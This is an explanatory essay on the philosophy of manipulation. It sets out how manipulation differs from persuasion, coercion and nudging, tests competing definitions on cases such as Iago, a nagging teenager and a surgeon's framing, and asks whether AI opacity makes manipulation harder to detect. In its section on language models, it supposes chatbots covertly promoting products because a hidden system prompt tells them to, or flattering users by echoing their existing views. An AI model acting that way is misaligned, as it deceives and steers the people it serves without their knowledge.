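# What counts as manipulation, and whether AI opacity makes it harder to detect

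## Manipulation, persuasion and coercion: the distinctions and the test cases

Manipulation is a form of influence over what people believe, feel or choose. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and evidence to weigh, and coercion, which uses force, or threats that leave no acceptable alternative. In everyday speech, calling someone manipulative is normally a criticism. Until recently, few philosophers studied manipulation for its own sake. It came up mostly in medical ethics, where many writers hold that consent is not valid if someone manipulated the patient into giving it. The literature has since grown much larger because of worries about advertising, political campaigning, social media and artificial intelligence, but there is still no agreed definition.

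*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with an example. Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. Giving her reasons has failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag her until she gives in. He can let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y. He can also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, a tactic commonly called gaslighting. In each case, Tonya is the target, the person whose beliefs, feelings or choices someone tries to influence.

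People call all of these tactics manipulation, though whether some of them qualify depends on the details. If Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about it may be ordinary moral criticism. Much of the difficulty in defining manipulation comes from how little these tactics have in common. Exaggeration misleads the target, for example, while nagging usually misleads nobody.

The word "manipulation" also covers changing a person's situation rather than their mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, borrows an example from Joel Rudinow about a man whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. The man climbs a water tower, and the police take him for a suicide risk and bring him back to the clinic, which now has to admit him. He has changed what the police believe, but he has changed only the situation of the clinic's admitting officer, who knows what he is doing. Noggle calls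 the first psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation, and counts the redrawing of electoral districts as situational. Campaign messages and chatbot replies can only work by affecting the mind, so psychological manipulation is the kind that matters for them. The free-will debate uses "manipulation" for a separate topic, in which philosophers imagine someone reprogramming a whole mind by brain surgery or supernatural means.

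### The neighbouring kinds of influence

Rational persuasion leaves the outcome to the target's own assessment. It succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives these examples of coercion: a law backed by penalties, an employer who threatens to fire anyone who will not work on Saturdays, and a thief who demands your money or your life. He points out that coerced people do have alternatives, such as paying the fine or going to jail, but that these alternatives are bad. Coercion is also usually open, because a threat gives people no reason to comply unless they notice it.

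Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. It is broader than lying, which requires a statement that the speaker does not believe. On Sunstein's account, an airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" and doesn't mention another $100 in fees has deceived its customers without lying. Deception and manipulation overlap, but a person can manipulate someone by nagging or sulking without causing any false belief.

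A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to lead people to choose better. The term comes from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. *Citizen approval of nudging interventions promoting healthy eating* counts putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria as a nudge, but not banning junk food or raising its price. Whether nudges are a kind of manipulation is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

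In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King defined manipulation roughly as all influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion, a scheme that became standard in bioethics. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this category is far too broad. It would include offering students extra credit for attending a lecture, or complimenting your wife to cheer her up after a bad day. Noggle adds the example of dressing up for a job interview, which tells the employer very little about what the applicant is like on other days. Few people would call any of these acts manipulation.

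Treating "manipulation" as a technical term that carries no blame would leave the original problem of saying which members of this large class deserve the blame that the ordinary word expresses. Another weakness of the leftover definition, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation*, is that it is only as clear as the accounts of persuasion and coercion it depends on, and neither type of influence is well understood.

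Blumenthal-Barby drops the word "manipulation" and speaks instead of "nonargumentative influence", which comes in two types. Reason-bypassing influence, such as a default setting or a subtle choice of wording, goes around the target's reasoning and often escapes notice. Reason-countering influence, such as social pressure or an appeal to fear, pushes against the target's reasoning, and the target is often well aware of it. The division is useful even to those who keep the word "manipulation", because a definition that fits one type may well miss the other.

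Writers on AI have mostly kept the three-way scheme and given manipulation, the middle category, a positive definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, describes it as covertly subverting or undermining a person's decision-making. These definitions avoid the problem of the extra credit and the compliment, but they assume that manipulation is at least partly hidden from its target, which philosophers dispute. A parent knows exactly what a nagging child is doing, so open nagging would not normally count as manipulation under either definition.

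### Two questions

Noggle distinguishes two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is wrong. If manipulation is all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is wrong in all circumstances, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by rational persuasion or, where it is permissible, coercion. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so one of the two premises must be rejected.

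Some philosophers think "manipulative" is like "cruel" or "generous", a word that both describes an act and judges it. Sunstein prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, since a doctor might manipulate a patient out of a serious health risk and be right to do it. Jongepier and Klenk report another argument for separating definition from judgment, which they take from Allen Wood. Calling social media manipulative seems to explain something about what is wrong with it, but it would explain much less if "manipulative" simply meant "influential in a wrongful way". This argument is fairly persuasive. The separation is also useful in practice, because two people can agree on what a chatbot did to its user and still disagree about whether it was wrong, and they will have a more productive discussion if they know that this is their disagreement.

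### Five test cases

Most philosophical work on the identification question uses what Jongepier and Klenk call the method of cases. A philosopher proposes conditions for manipulation and checks whether they sort a set of examples in line with people's intuitions. Jongepier and Klenk acknowledge that this reliance on intuitions is a weakness. The intuitions in the literature may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies, and surveys of the general public have their own difficulties.

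Ordinary judges disagree about whether a conversation is manipulative. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of whether language models can detect manipulation in conversations, five college students marked dialogues as manipulative or not. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They found shaming and anger fairly easy to classify but had more trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

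The method is still useful. Jongepier and Klenk adapt a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. A definition that misses a central case has a serious flaw, while a surprising result on a borderline case may only mean that we have learned something from the definition. Of the five cases below, the first is central, the second is nearly so, and the other three are disputed to varying degrees.

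**Iago.** In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's friend while persuading him that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. He feeds Othello's suspicions and leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Othello kills her. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, treat this as the paradigm of manipulation, and there is no real dissent. Iago hides his purpose, plants false beliefs and stirs up unwarranted jealousy, so nearly every account classifies his conduct as manipulation, and the case is little help in choosing between them.

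**The teenager.** A teenager wants a new phone and asks for it at breakfast, after school and again at dinner, until a parent gives in. The parent knows what the teenager wants and how the teenager is trying to get it. Most writers count nagging as manipulation, and Noggle includes a child nagging for ice cream among his everyday examples. This case is less widely agreed on than Iago's, though, and some readers will think the teenager merely annoying. Jongepier and Klenk note that those who believe manipulation must be hidden could call such pressure a form of coercion instead. That seems a stretch here, because the parent can say no and put up with some complaining, which is an acceptable alternative by any ordinary standard.

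**The surgeon.** A surgeon who thinks an operation is best for a patient says that it has a 90% survival rate, rather than the equivalent 10% fatality rate. This wording can affect the patient's choice, which psychologists call the framing effect. In the experiment in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, lists other studies in which framing changed preferences between treatments, but rates several of them as low in quality. Framing is one kind of nudge, and Stacey Kusterbeck reported that Aliza Olive and colleagues found some kind of nudging in transcripts of 63 out of 70 meetings between intensive-care physicians and the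 families of sick children.

People reasonably disagree about the surgeon. Blumenthal-Barby observes that the patient's own verdict may depend on how someone describes the influence afterwards. Two descriptions of the same conversation can both be true and still lead to different verdicts. The patient may well object if told that the surgeon chose the wording to make consent more likely, but may approve if told that the surgeon wanted to avoid frightening a person who tends to overestimate risks, and thought the operation fitted that person's values.

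Defenders of nudging also argue more generally that some framing is unavoidable. A physician has to report the outcome as a survival rate or a fatality rate, and even one who gives both has to give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. They conclude that if people will be pushed one way or another regardless, choosing the direction on purpose is not manipulative.

Noggle replies with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out through the doors just as they close, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that obviously does not excuse the bump Jones intended. Likewise, people cannot escape unplanned influences, but that does not by itself entitle anyone to use such influences deliberately.

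The reply succeeds against the argument as stated, but it proves less than critics of nudging might want. Jones harms his rival for his own gain, whereas the surgeon may be trying to help. The story rules out an excuse, but it doesn't settle whether the surgeon manipulates the patient. Noggle reports no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

There is also a dispute about whether the patient makes a mistake in responding to the frame. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* denies that rational people must always treat logically equivalent statements alike. If a patient can sensibly hear "90% survive" as a hint that the surgeon recommends the operation, the wording gives the patient information to reason with, which makes the case somewhat closer to persuasion.

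**The cigarette packet.** A government requires cigarette packets to carry a frightening photograph of someone with a life-threatening illness. The smoker already knows that smoking causes the illness, so the photograph adds no information and only makes a known danger vivid. Noggle thinks the photograph is not obviously manipulative, and Blumenthal-Barby guesses that most people would endorse this influence on their decisions, or at least not reject it. A public health agency is supposed to discourage smoking, and it competes with tobacco advertising that does not rely on argument either. Blumenthal-Barby concedes that some people may see it as a scare tactic by an overbearing agency.

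Earlier studies cited in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* found that people prefer open nudges to covert ones, and nudges that engage deliberate thinking to those that rely on automatic reactions, because the preferred kinds seem less manipulative. The photograph on the packet is open, but *What Is a Nudge?* classes graphic warnings as nudges that rely on automatic reactions, which surveys in several countries have found less popular than nudges that educate. Someone who cares mainly about openness and someone who cares mainly about reasoning could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the packet.

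**The engagement algorithm.** A company builds a program that tries out different content, layouts and notifications on its platform's users and keeps whatever raises engagement, roughly the time and activity they give to the platform. Suppose the program settles on a notification that makes users anxious about missing a friend's message. No employee thought of this or approved it. Noggle finds it plausible that such a program would end up influencing users in ways we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Sunstein has a similar example, a video feed that learns what each user will click on. Some users, many of them teenagers, seem to become addicted to it. People tend to be uneasy about the effect in such cases, but they disagree about whether "manipulation" is the right word when nobody picked the tactic, and about whom to hold responsible if it is.

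### Language models and the question of detection

The engagement algorithm selects among messages and designs, whereas a generative language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its own messages. It produces text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous quantity of text, during which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program. Developers then train it further on examples and scored answers, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of reply that earned a high score. Finally, a company that builds a product on the model usually supplies a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives along with the user's question and that the user usually does not see. The system prompt might set a polite tone, and it might also tell the model to recommend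 the company's own products.

The five test cases come with their facts stated. The audience of *Othello* hears Iago explain his plans when he is alone on stage, but Othello hears only a worried friend. A person who asks a chatbot about a proposed tax is in Othello's position. The same three paragraphs in favour of the tax could come from a model that has summarised the evidence fairly, one whose system prompt tells it to support the tax, or one whose training rewarded agreement with whatever the user already seemed to believe. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators and model developers among those who can shape a system's behaviour through default settings and commercial incentives, and concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

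People hide their motives too, and Othello never had access to Iago's mind. But Jongepier and Klenk think that with human manipulation we typically know who did it, as when Iago's wife Emilia eventually exposes him, whereas online it is often unclear that anyone has been manipulating us. Whether AI makes manipulation harder to detect depends on which facts a person would need to call an influence manipulative, and on who can obtain them.

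## Hidden influence and interference with reasoning

Rational persuasion works through a person's ability to weigh reasons, so one obvious way to define manipulation is by its effect on that ability. Philosophers have proposed several such definitions, which differ on how much manipulation must interfere with reasoning. Under the strictest, influence is manipulation only if the target's reasoning plays no part in it, while under the loosest, one person can manipulate another using only sound arguments.

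### Bypassing reason altogether

On the strict view, manipulation is influence that produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising, in which a message urging people to drink Coke appears too briefly for them to notice, and they go and buy one. Noggle cautions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning are almost certainly much weaker than people imagine. They would still clearly be manipulative if they worked as popularly portrayed.

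Purer examples come from the free-will debate. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the philosopher Moti Gorin (2014) borrows one from Alfred Mele about a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder. The dean hires psychologists who bypass Beth's judgment entirely, brainwashing her into having the values of a highly productive scholar and erasing whatever was holding her back.

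Eric Cave distinguishes a person's "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from unconscious motives, and he calls influence that engages the unconscious motives "motive manipulation". In an example Gorin takes from Cave, two people are on their way to a play that one of them does not want to see. The reluctant one triggers the other's half-buried compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play.

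Not all manipulation works like this, and Cave does not claim that it does. When Irving exaggerates the advantages of X or makes Tonya feel guilty about Y, she thinks about what he has said and then decides. Gorin makes the same point with a candidate, Jones, who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at his rallies to attract religious conservatives. If they vote for him because of it, he has plausibly manipulated them. Yet his plan depends on their reasoning, since they have to notice the quotations, infer that he is like them, and treat that as a reason to vote for him. Iago likewise needs Othello to draw a conclusion from the handkerchief. Literally bypassing someone's reasoning may be enough to make an influence manipulative, but defining manipulation that way would exclude almost everything that people ordinarily call manipulation.

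### Influence that escapes notice

A looser requirement is that the influence escapes the target's notice and so bypasses her conscious reasoning. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested this in 1981, describing manipulation as influence whose target does not know or understand how it affects her. In 2005 Alan Strudler offered a related condition, that the manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. He thought this condition was sufficient for manipulation but not a full account of it.

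The best-known version comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by seeking out and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The second condition is needed because people overlook many things they would notice if they looked. The definition also requires intention and exploitation, so a nurse treating a patient under anaesthetic is not manipulating the patient, even though the patient is unaware of what the nurse is doing.

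The account assumes that people can allow for influences they know about. A shopper who realises that a sales assistant is flattering him can discount the flattery. If he doesn't realise, he cannot correct for it, and when he finds out later he will feel "played", as Susser and colleagues put it. On their view, deception is a special case of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way of influencing someone covertly. They also sort nudges by whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. A nutrition label is open and encourages people to think, so it is not manipulative, whereas putting the healthy food at eye level plausibly is. The surgeon who says "90% survive" to get consent would probably count as a manipulator too, because the patient hears every word but is unlikely to notice that the choice between two equivalent figures is affecting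 the decision.

The account also clearly separates manipulation from coercion. In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), Michael Klenk thinks this is its greatest attraction, although he rejects the account. He argues that an account that doesn't require concealment faces a dilemma. If the target goes along with an open influence willingly, it is hard to see what is wrong with the influence, and if the target goes along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion.

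### What exactly is hidden?

"Hidden influence" can mean several things. The target may not know that anyone is influencing them at all, as with a cafeteria customer who has never wondered who arranges the food. They may know about the influence but not how it works, like the surgeon's patient. Or they may understand both and be wrong about its purpose. Othello knows that Iago is giving him advice, and is disastrously wrong about why. (Users of chatbots seldom know how the program arrived at its wording, and whether that makes its influence hidden is a separate question.)

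The nagging teenager hides none of this from the parent, so the nagging fails the test whichever meaning of "hidden" we choose.

Guilt trips can be just as open. Klenk quotes a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York, a city her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that if she goes, he and her mother will be sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. Janice can be fully aware that her father is using guilt to keep her at home and still feel too guilty to go. She may be unsure what she owes her parents, and so how guilty she ought to feel, but Mike has not concealed anything about himself.

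Gorin gives a nastier example in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, an undated working draft. A man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, and he sets out to make her relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide his intentions. After a stressful event she gives in, her work suffers, and he gets the job.

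Klenk also uses a weaker counterexample, a story about Japanese propaganda in the Second World War that promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew it was a trick. But the propagandists were counting on white soldiers not to know that their Black comrades had seen through it, so the plan did exploit somebody's ignorance.

Susser and colleagues anticipate the objection about open guilt trips. They suspect that in such cases someone has usually tried to apply guilt covertly and failed to hide it. That may well be true of many guilt trips, but not of the teenager, who doesn't try to hide it, or of the colleague with the drinks.

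Klenk has another objection that does not rely on examples of open manipulation. A car salesman invites a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model, and the buyer notices the appeal to his pride. Klenk argues that the hidden-influence account implies no manipulation took place, because the buyer noticed. In his view, whether the salesman manipulated him should depend on what the salesman did, not on how alert the buyer was. He adds that the account seems to put some of the blame on victims who could have seen through the trick, and that it would encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

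This objection is weaker than the counterexamples. A lie deceives only the people who believe it, but we don't conclude that an unsuccessful liar has done nothing wrong or that victims of fraud are to blame for it. Susser and colleagues can treat manipulation the same way. They describe trying to hide the influence as central to manipulation, and say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target remains unaware. The salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, and we can criticise him for trying.

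Jongepier and Klenk mention another defence, which is that people may know something in a detached way without having it properly in view. Someone captivated by a first date may know that the other person is being charming on purpose but be in no state to use that knowledge. This is plausible for charm, and perhaps for an evening spent scrolling through social media. It doesn't work for the parent, who has been hearing about the phone almost constantly since breakfast and so has the pressure fully in view.

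Hidden influence is better regarded as one common and particularly worrying kind of manipulation than as the only kind. A defender of the account could still insist that open pressure is never manipulation, whatever people usually say. Klenk points out that this would make a complaint by the philosopher Allen Wood nonsensical. Wood finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them. One may disagree with him, but he does not seem to be misusing the word "manipulate".

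### Hidden and deniable purposes

Some philosophers hold that manipulation conceals only the influencer's purpose. According to Radim Belohrad, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and people drop their guard when they misunderstand what someone is after. In Gorin's example, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes it, and she has heard it from many others, but he would have said it even if the reorganisation had been a disaster, because he has just had a bad performance review and wants her to like him. Lucinda acquires no false belief about her work, but she is wrong about why he is praising it.

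Belohrad's view fits the cases of Carlos and Iago well, but it fits the teenager's case badly because everyone in the house knows what the teenager intends. It also fits badly when adolescents pressure a friend to smoke, since their intentions are just as obvious.

Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, gives a more flexible definition. It covers intentional attempts to get people to want or do something other than what the influencer thinks they want, by methods that "obscure and render deniable" the influencer's intentions. His examples include a lobbying group that makes its leaflets look like utility bills and a legislator who breaks up an alliance between two colleagues so that each will need him instead.

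His reply to cases of apparently open manipulation is that plausible deniability is enough. This helps with some guilt trips. Janice may be certain that Mike is trying to stop her from going, but if she accuses him of it, he can answer that he was only telling her how her parents feel. Many people who have dealt with a manipulative relative or colleague will recognise the experience of knowing this privately without being able to prove it.

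Whitfield's definition does not help with nagging, since the teenager has asked for the phone outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same doubt about whether nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when the person doing them can deny the intention. Whitfield could reply that he is defining only political manipulation. But the same problem arises in one of his own political examples, in which a committee redraws an electoral map to concentrate the opposition's supporters in fewer districts. If the committee announced exactly what it was doing and why, the redrawing would no longer be manipulation on his definition, which is hard to accept.

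### Damage without bypassing

If much manipulation is open and works through the target's own thinking, perhaps its defining feature is that it makes that thinking worse. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This description sounds right, but which influences it covers depends largely on what counts as perverting.

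Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation makes the definition too broad. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks you to imagine being on the receiving end of what you are about to do, and the feeling may move you more than any fact. Hardly anyone would call that manipulation. We could say instead that emotions are often a rational response to the world, as anger at an injustice is, and that appeals to them can be rational persuasion. But then we need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is more or less the question we started with.

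Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. A graphic photograph on a cigarette packet might then be acceptable if it helps smokers give proper weight to a danger they tend to ignore. However, Hanna's condition needs a baseline for judging whether deliberation has worsened. Gorin imagines a doctor who uses the framing effect to get a severely depressed patient to make a choice that fits her own considered judgment but that she finds hard to make while depressed. Her deliberation is better than it would otherwise have been, but still poor compared with an ideally rational patient's. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) complain that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal, and that shortfall matters in the doctor's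 case.

Gorin himself thinks it is a mistake to look for damage. In his working draft, he describes someone who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To make sure you believe it, the liar spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check, all of which leave you better informed. If you later discovered the plan, you would reasonably conclude that the liar had been manipulating you all along.

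On Gorin's account, the problem is that the influence fails to track reasons. Someone trying to persuade you honestly wants you to be convinced by good reasons, so they will normally stop if they realise their argument is unsound, even if you are about to agree. A manipulator cares only whether the method works. Sometimes he knows that you have no good reason to do what he wants, as with the colleague who encourages the relapse. Sometimes you have good reasons, but they are not what moves him, as in the two months of honest advice. And sometimes he does act for the sake of your reasons but chooses his method only because it works, like a surgeon who wants what is best for the patient but chooses his wording purely because it will produce consent.

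Gorin's account covers the teenager, who repeats the request because repetition works, not because it adds anything new. The drawback is that the account is very broad. Jongepier and Klenk discuss Gorin's example of a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, an issue she cares nothing about. They think she manipulates the voters, though others may find her merely insincere. A barrister who offers a jury only sound arguments, but would gladly have used bad ones if they had seemed likely to work better, seems to be in the same position, yet we generally regard this as part of a barrister's job.

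Massimo Renzo's definition, published in 2025, is narrower, and his account of why manipulation is wrong builds on it. He defines manipulating people as intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo agrees with Gorin that manipulators use people's rational abilities instead of bypassing them. Iago, for example, controls the evidence Othello sees and relies on him to draw conclusions from it. But if the politician's arguments are good and are why people voted for her, those voters have not fallen short. Her private indifference would not be enough to make her a manipulator on Renzo's definition, as it would on Gorin's.

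### Which reasons?

All these definitions rely on the idea of responding well to reasons, but "reasons" is ambiguous. A person's reasons may be subjective, depending on what they already believe and value, or objective, depending on the facts. They may also be prudential, concerning the person's own interests, or moral. The Stanford entry treats this ambiguity as the main challenge for the whole approach, and it is easy to find cases where the meaning chosen changes whether an act counts as manipulation.

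Gorin's most extreme case is about Jacques, who believes that life would be meaningless without God and that a meaningless life would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, looks for the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques is convinced and kills himself. Almost everyone will feel that James did something monstrous, but whether he interfered with Jacques's response to reasons depends on which reasons we mean. Jacques reasoned well by the standard of his own beliefs and values, but if he had objective reasons to go on living, James led him to ignore them.

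In another of his cases, a doctor frames a treatment by its 10% death rate so that a ninety-year-old patient will refuse it. She wants every treatment that might help her, so her prudential reasons, at least as she sees them, favour accepting. The doctor thinks that the treatment is scarce and that a younger or healthier patient would benefit more. If he is right, she may have a moral reason to refuse, and his wording has led her to do what that reason supports, though not because of it. Renzo could still say that she acted for the wrong reason, but that reply works only if we have already decided which reason was the right one.

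Reasoning by a good procedure is similarly distinct from reaching a good conclusion. Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true, but leaves out some facts because she expects them to mislead him. She has interfered with his reasoning if reasoning well means considering the relevant evidence, but she may have helped if it means reaching the truth. Breakey judges her guilty of "rational manipulation".

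Iago's conduct counts as manipulation however we resolve this ambiguity, because Othello has reason not to kill his wife by any sensible standard. The ambiguity matters when the different kinds of reason conflict, as they often do in politics. A moving story about poor families might lead a wealthy voter to support a tax that will cost him a lot of money. Two people could agree on every fact about that story and still disagree about whether it made his reasoning worse, because one thinks voters should look after their own interests and the other thinks they should vote for the common good.

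### What an observer would have to know

On most of these accounts, a hospital's ethics committee could not determine whether the surgeon manipulated the patient, even with a complete recording of their conversation.

To show that the wording literally bypassed her reasoning, the committee would need evidence about the psychological process that led to her choice. The surgeon's motives would be irrelevant. To apply the hidden-influence account, it would need to know what the patient noticed, what she could easily have worked out, and whether the surgeon chose the wording on purpose. A retired statistician might have automatically converted the survival rate into a death rate, which would make the wording's influence much less hidden from her than from another patient. Asking patients afterwards would help, but those who never noticed the influence could not report it.

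Belohrad's view requires comparing the surgeon's real purpose with the one the patient attributed to him. On Whitfield's view, it is enough that the surgeon's purpose was obscure and that he could plausibly deny it. But the more plausibly he can deny the purpose, the harder it is for the committee to show that he had it.

To apply Hanna's condition, the committee would have to estimate how the patient would have deliberated if she had heard the figures presented differently, and then decide which deliberation was better. Renzo's definition would require the committee to judge what reasons she really had and find evidence that the surgeon intended her not to respond to them properly.

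The recording is least useful under Gorin's account, which depends on why the surgeon chose those words and whether he would still have chosen them if they had given her a worse basis for deciding. In the story of the two months of good advice, a transcript would contain only true statements and sound arguments. The victim learns about the plan a year later, by reading the manipulator's journal.

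## Trickery, pressure and induced mistakes

On the trickery account, manipulating people means trying to put them into a faulty state of mind, whatever happens to their reasoning along the way. The liar who gave two months of good advice counts as a manipulator because the liar was preparing to make someone believe something false. The pressure account starts instead from nagging and emotional blackmail, where the target may not be in a faulty state of mind. Several philosophers have tried to combine the two accounts, and others have concluded that no definition will work.

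### Leading someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) begins with eight cases that seem to have little in common. They include a swindler posing as a police officer, a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries, and Satan tempting Christ to break his fast. In another, B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle thinks the common factor is an attempt to lead someone astray. He pictures the mind as having levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. On his view, to act manipulatively is to try to move another person's levers away from those settings.

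Beliefs ought to be true, so the simplest way to manipulate them is to lie. Noggle adds that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the matter at hand. A manipulator can violate this norm without saying anything false, by raising red herrings, omitting important facts as the charity does, or burying them under trivial ones.

A person's desires should match what they believe they have most reason to do. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Christ already knows this, but Satan hopes the reminder will make his desire to eat stronger than his commitment to the fast.

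Emotions should rest on true beliefs, unlike Othello's jealousy, and they should suit the occasion. When Mary has to cancel a picnic, Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her, though the cancellation warrants only mild sadness. Emotions should also draw attention to what matters for the decision being made. When Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds Jill that she may soon lose her job, because anxiety makes her easier to bully. Her fear may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit.

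On this account no technique is manipulative in itself. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail isn't manipulating you if he wants you to give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, but he is if he thinks you already care enough and wants you to care too much. A health agency that puts a frightening photograph on cigarette packets isn't manipulating smokers if it believes they underrate the danger. The surgeon who says "90% survive" isn't manipulating his patient if he thinks the figure will correct an exaggerated fear, but he is if he expects it to make her more confident than she should be.

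Claudia Mills had published a narrower definition in 1995, in which manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. This fits a good deal of propaganda, but it requires the manipulator to offer a reason. Barnhill's workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, gives the example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers. The smell makes them more inclined to bid without giving them any reason to.

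Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account. It explains why the homeowner manipulates the buyers, while a baker who puts fresh cookies by an open window does not manipulate passersby. The smell is an acceptable motive for buying a cookie but a poor one for buying a house. But she finds the account too broad, and uses invented scenes about President George W. Bush to argue this. In one, Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a tough cowboy to get him to approve torture and invade Iraq. In another, Karl Rove tells Bush that the same decisions will get him re-elected. A president who starts a war to keep his job falls well short of the ideals for desire and emotion, so Rove would also be a manipulator under Noggle's definition, but Barnhill thinks he is only giving information and advice.

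She concludes that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically go against their self-interest, or are likely to in the circumstances. Because she says "typically", her account also covers manipulation that happens to benefit its target, such as a nurse flirting with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine.

Her condition gives the results she wants for the scenes about Bush, but odd ones elsewhere in politics. Suppose a candidate stirs up far more greed in wealthy voters than he himself thinks decent, to get them to vote for a tax cut. On Barnhill's definition he probably isn't manipulating them, but a rival who stirred up equally excessive pity for the poor would be. It is hard to see why whether a candidate is manipulating voters should depend on which emotion he exaggerates.

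### Whose standard counts

Suppose a man is convinced that the water company is poisoning his town. He goes door to door with photographs of sick children and false figures that he believes, and he frightens a lot of people. The water is safe, so he has put his neighbours into a faulty state of mind by an objective standard, but not by his own, since he thinks they should be this frightened.

Noggle chooses the influencer's standard, so this man is not a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. One of his main arguments is that manipulation should work like lying. People lie when they assert what they don't believe, even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people cannot tell when they are breaking it. We may be wrong about what is true or appropriate, but we can know whether we are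 trying to lead someone astray.

Noggle reports an objection to this view from Gillian Brock, that an advertiser who sincerely believes in the product but uses non-rational persuasion still strikes some people as manipulative. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Barnhill came to think that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. The neighbours' case supports Hanna's view, since their fear is just as unwarranted as if the man had made up the figures. But under an objective standard, a cynic who invented a scare that happened to be accurate would not count as manipulative. The standard also requires a correct answer to how much fear, anger or sympathy an issue deserves, which political opponents often disagree about.

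Some of this disagreement goes away if we separate what the man did from what happened to his neighbours. Noggle is defining what it is to act manipulatively, not everything that can go wrong when one person influences another. He allows that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears may be worse than one who is only pretending. We can say that the man with the photographs badly misled his neighbours and should have checked his figures without deciding whether to call him a manipulator.

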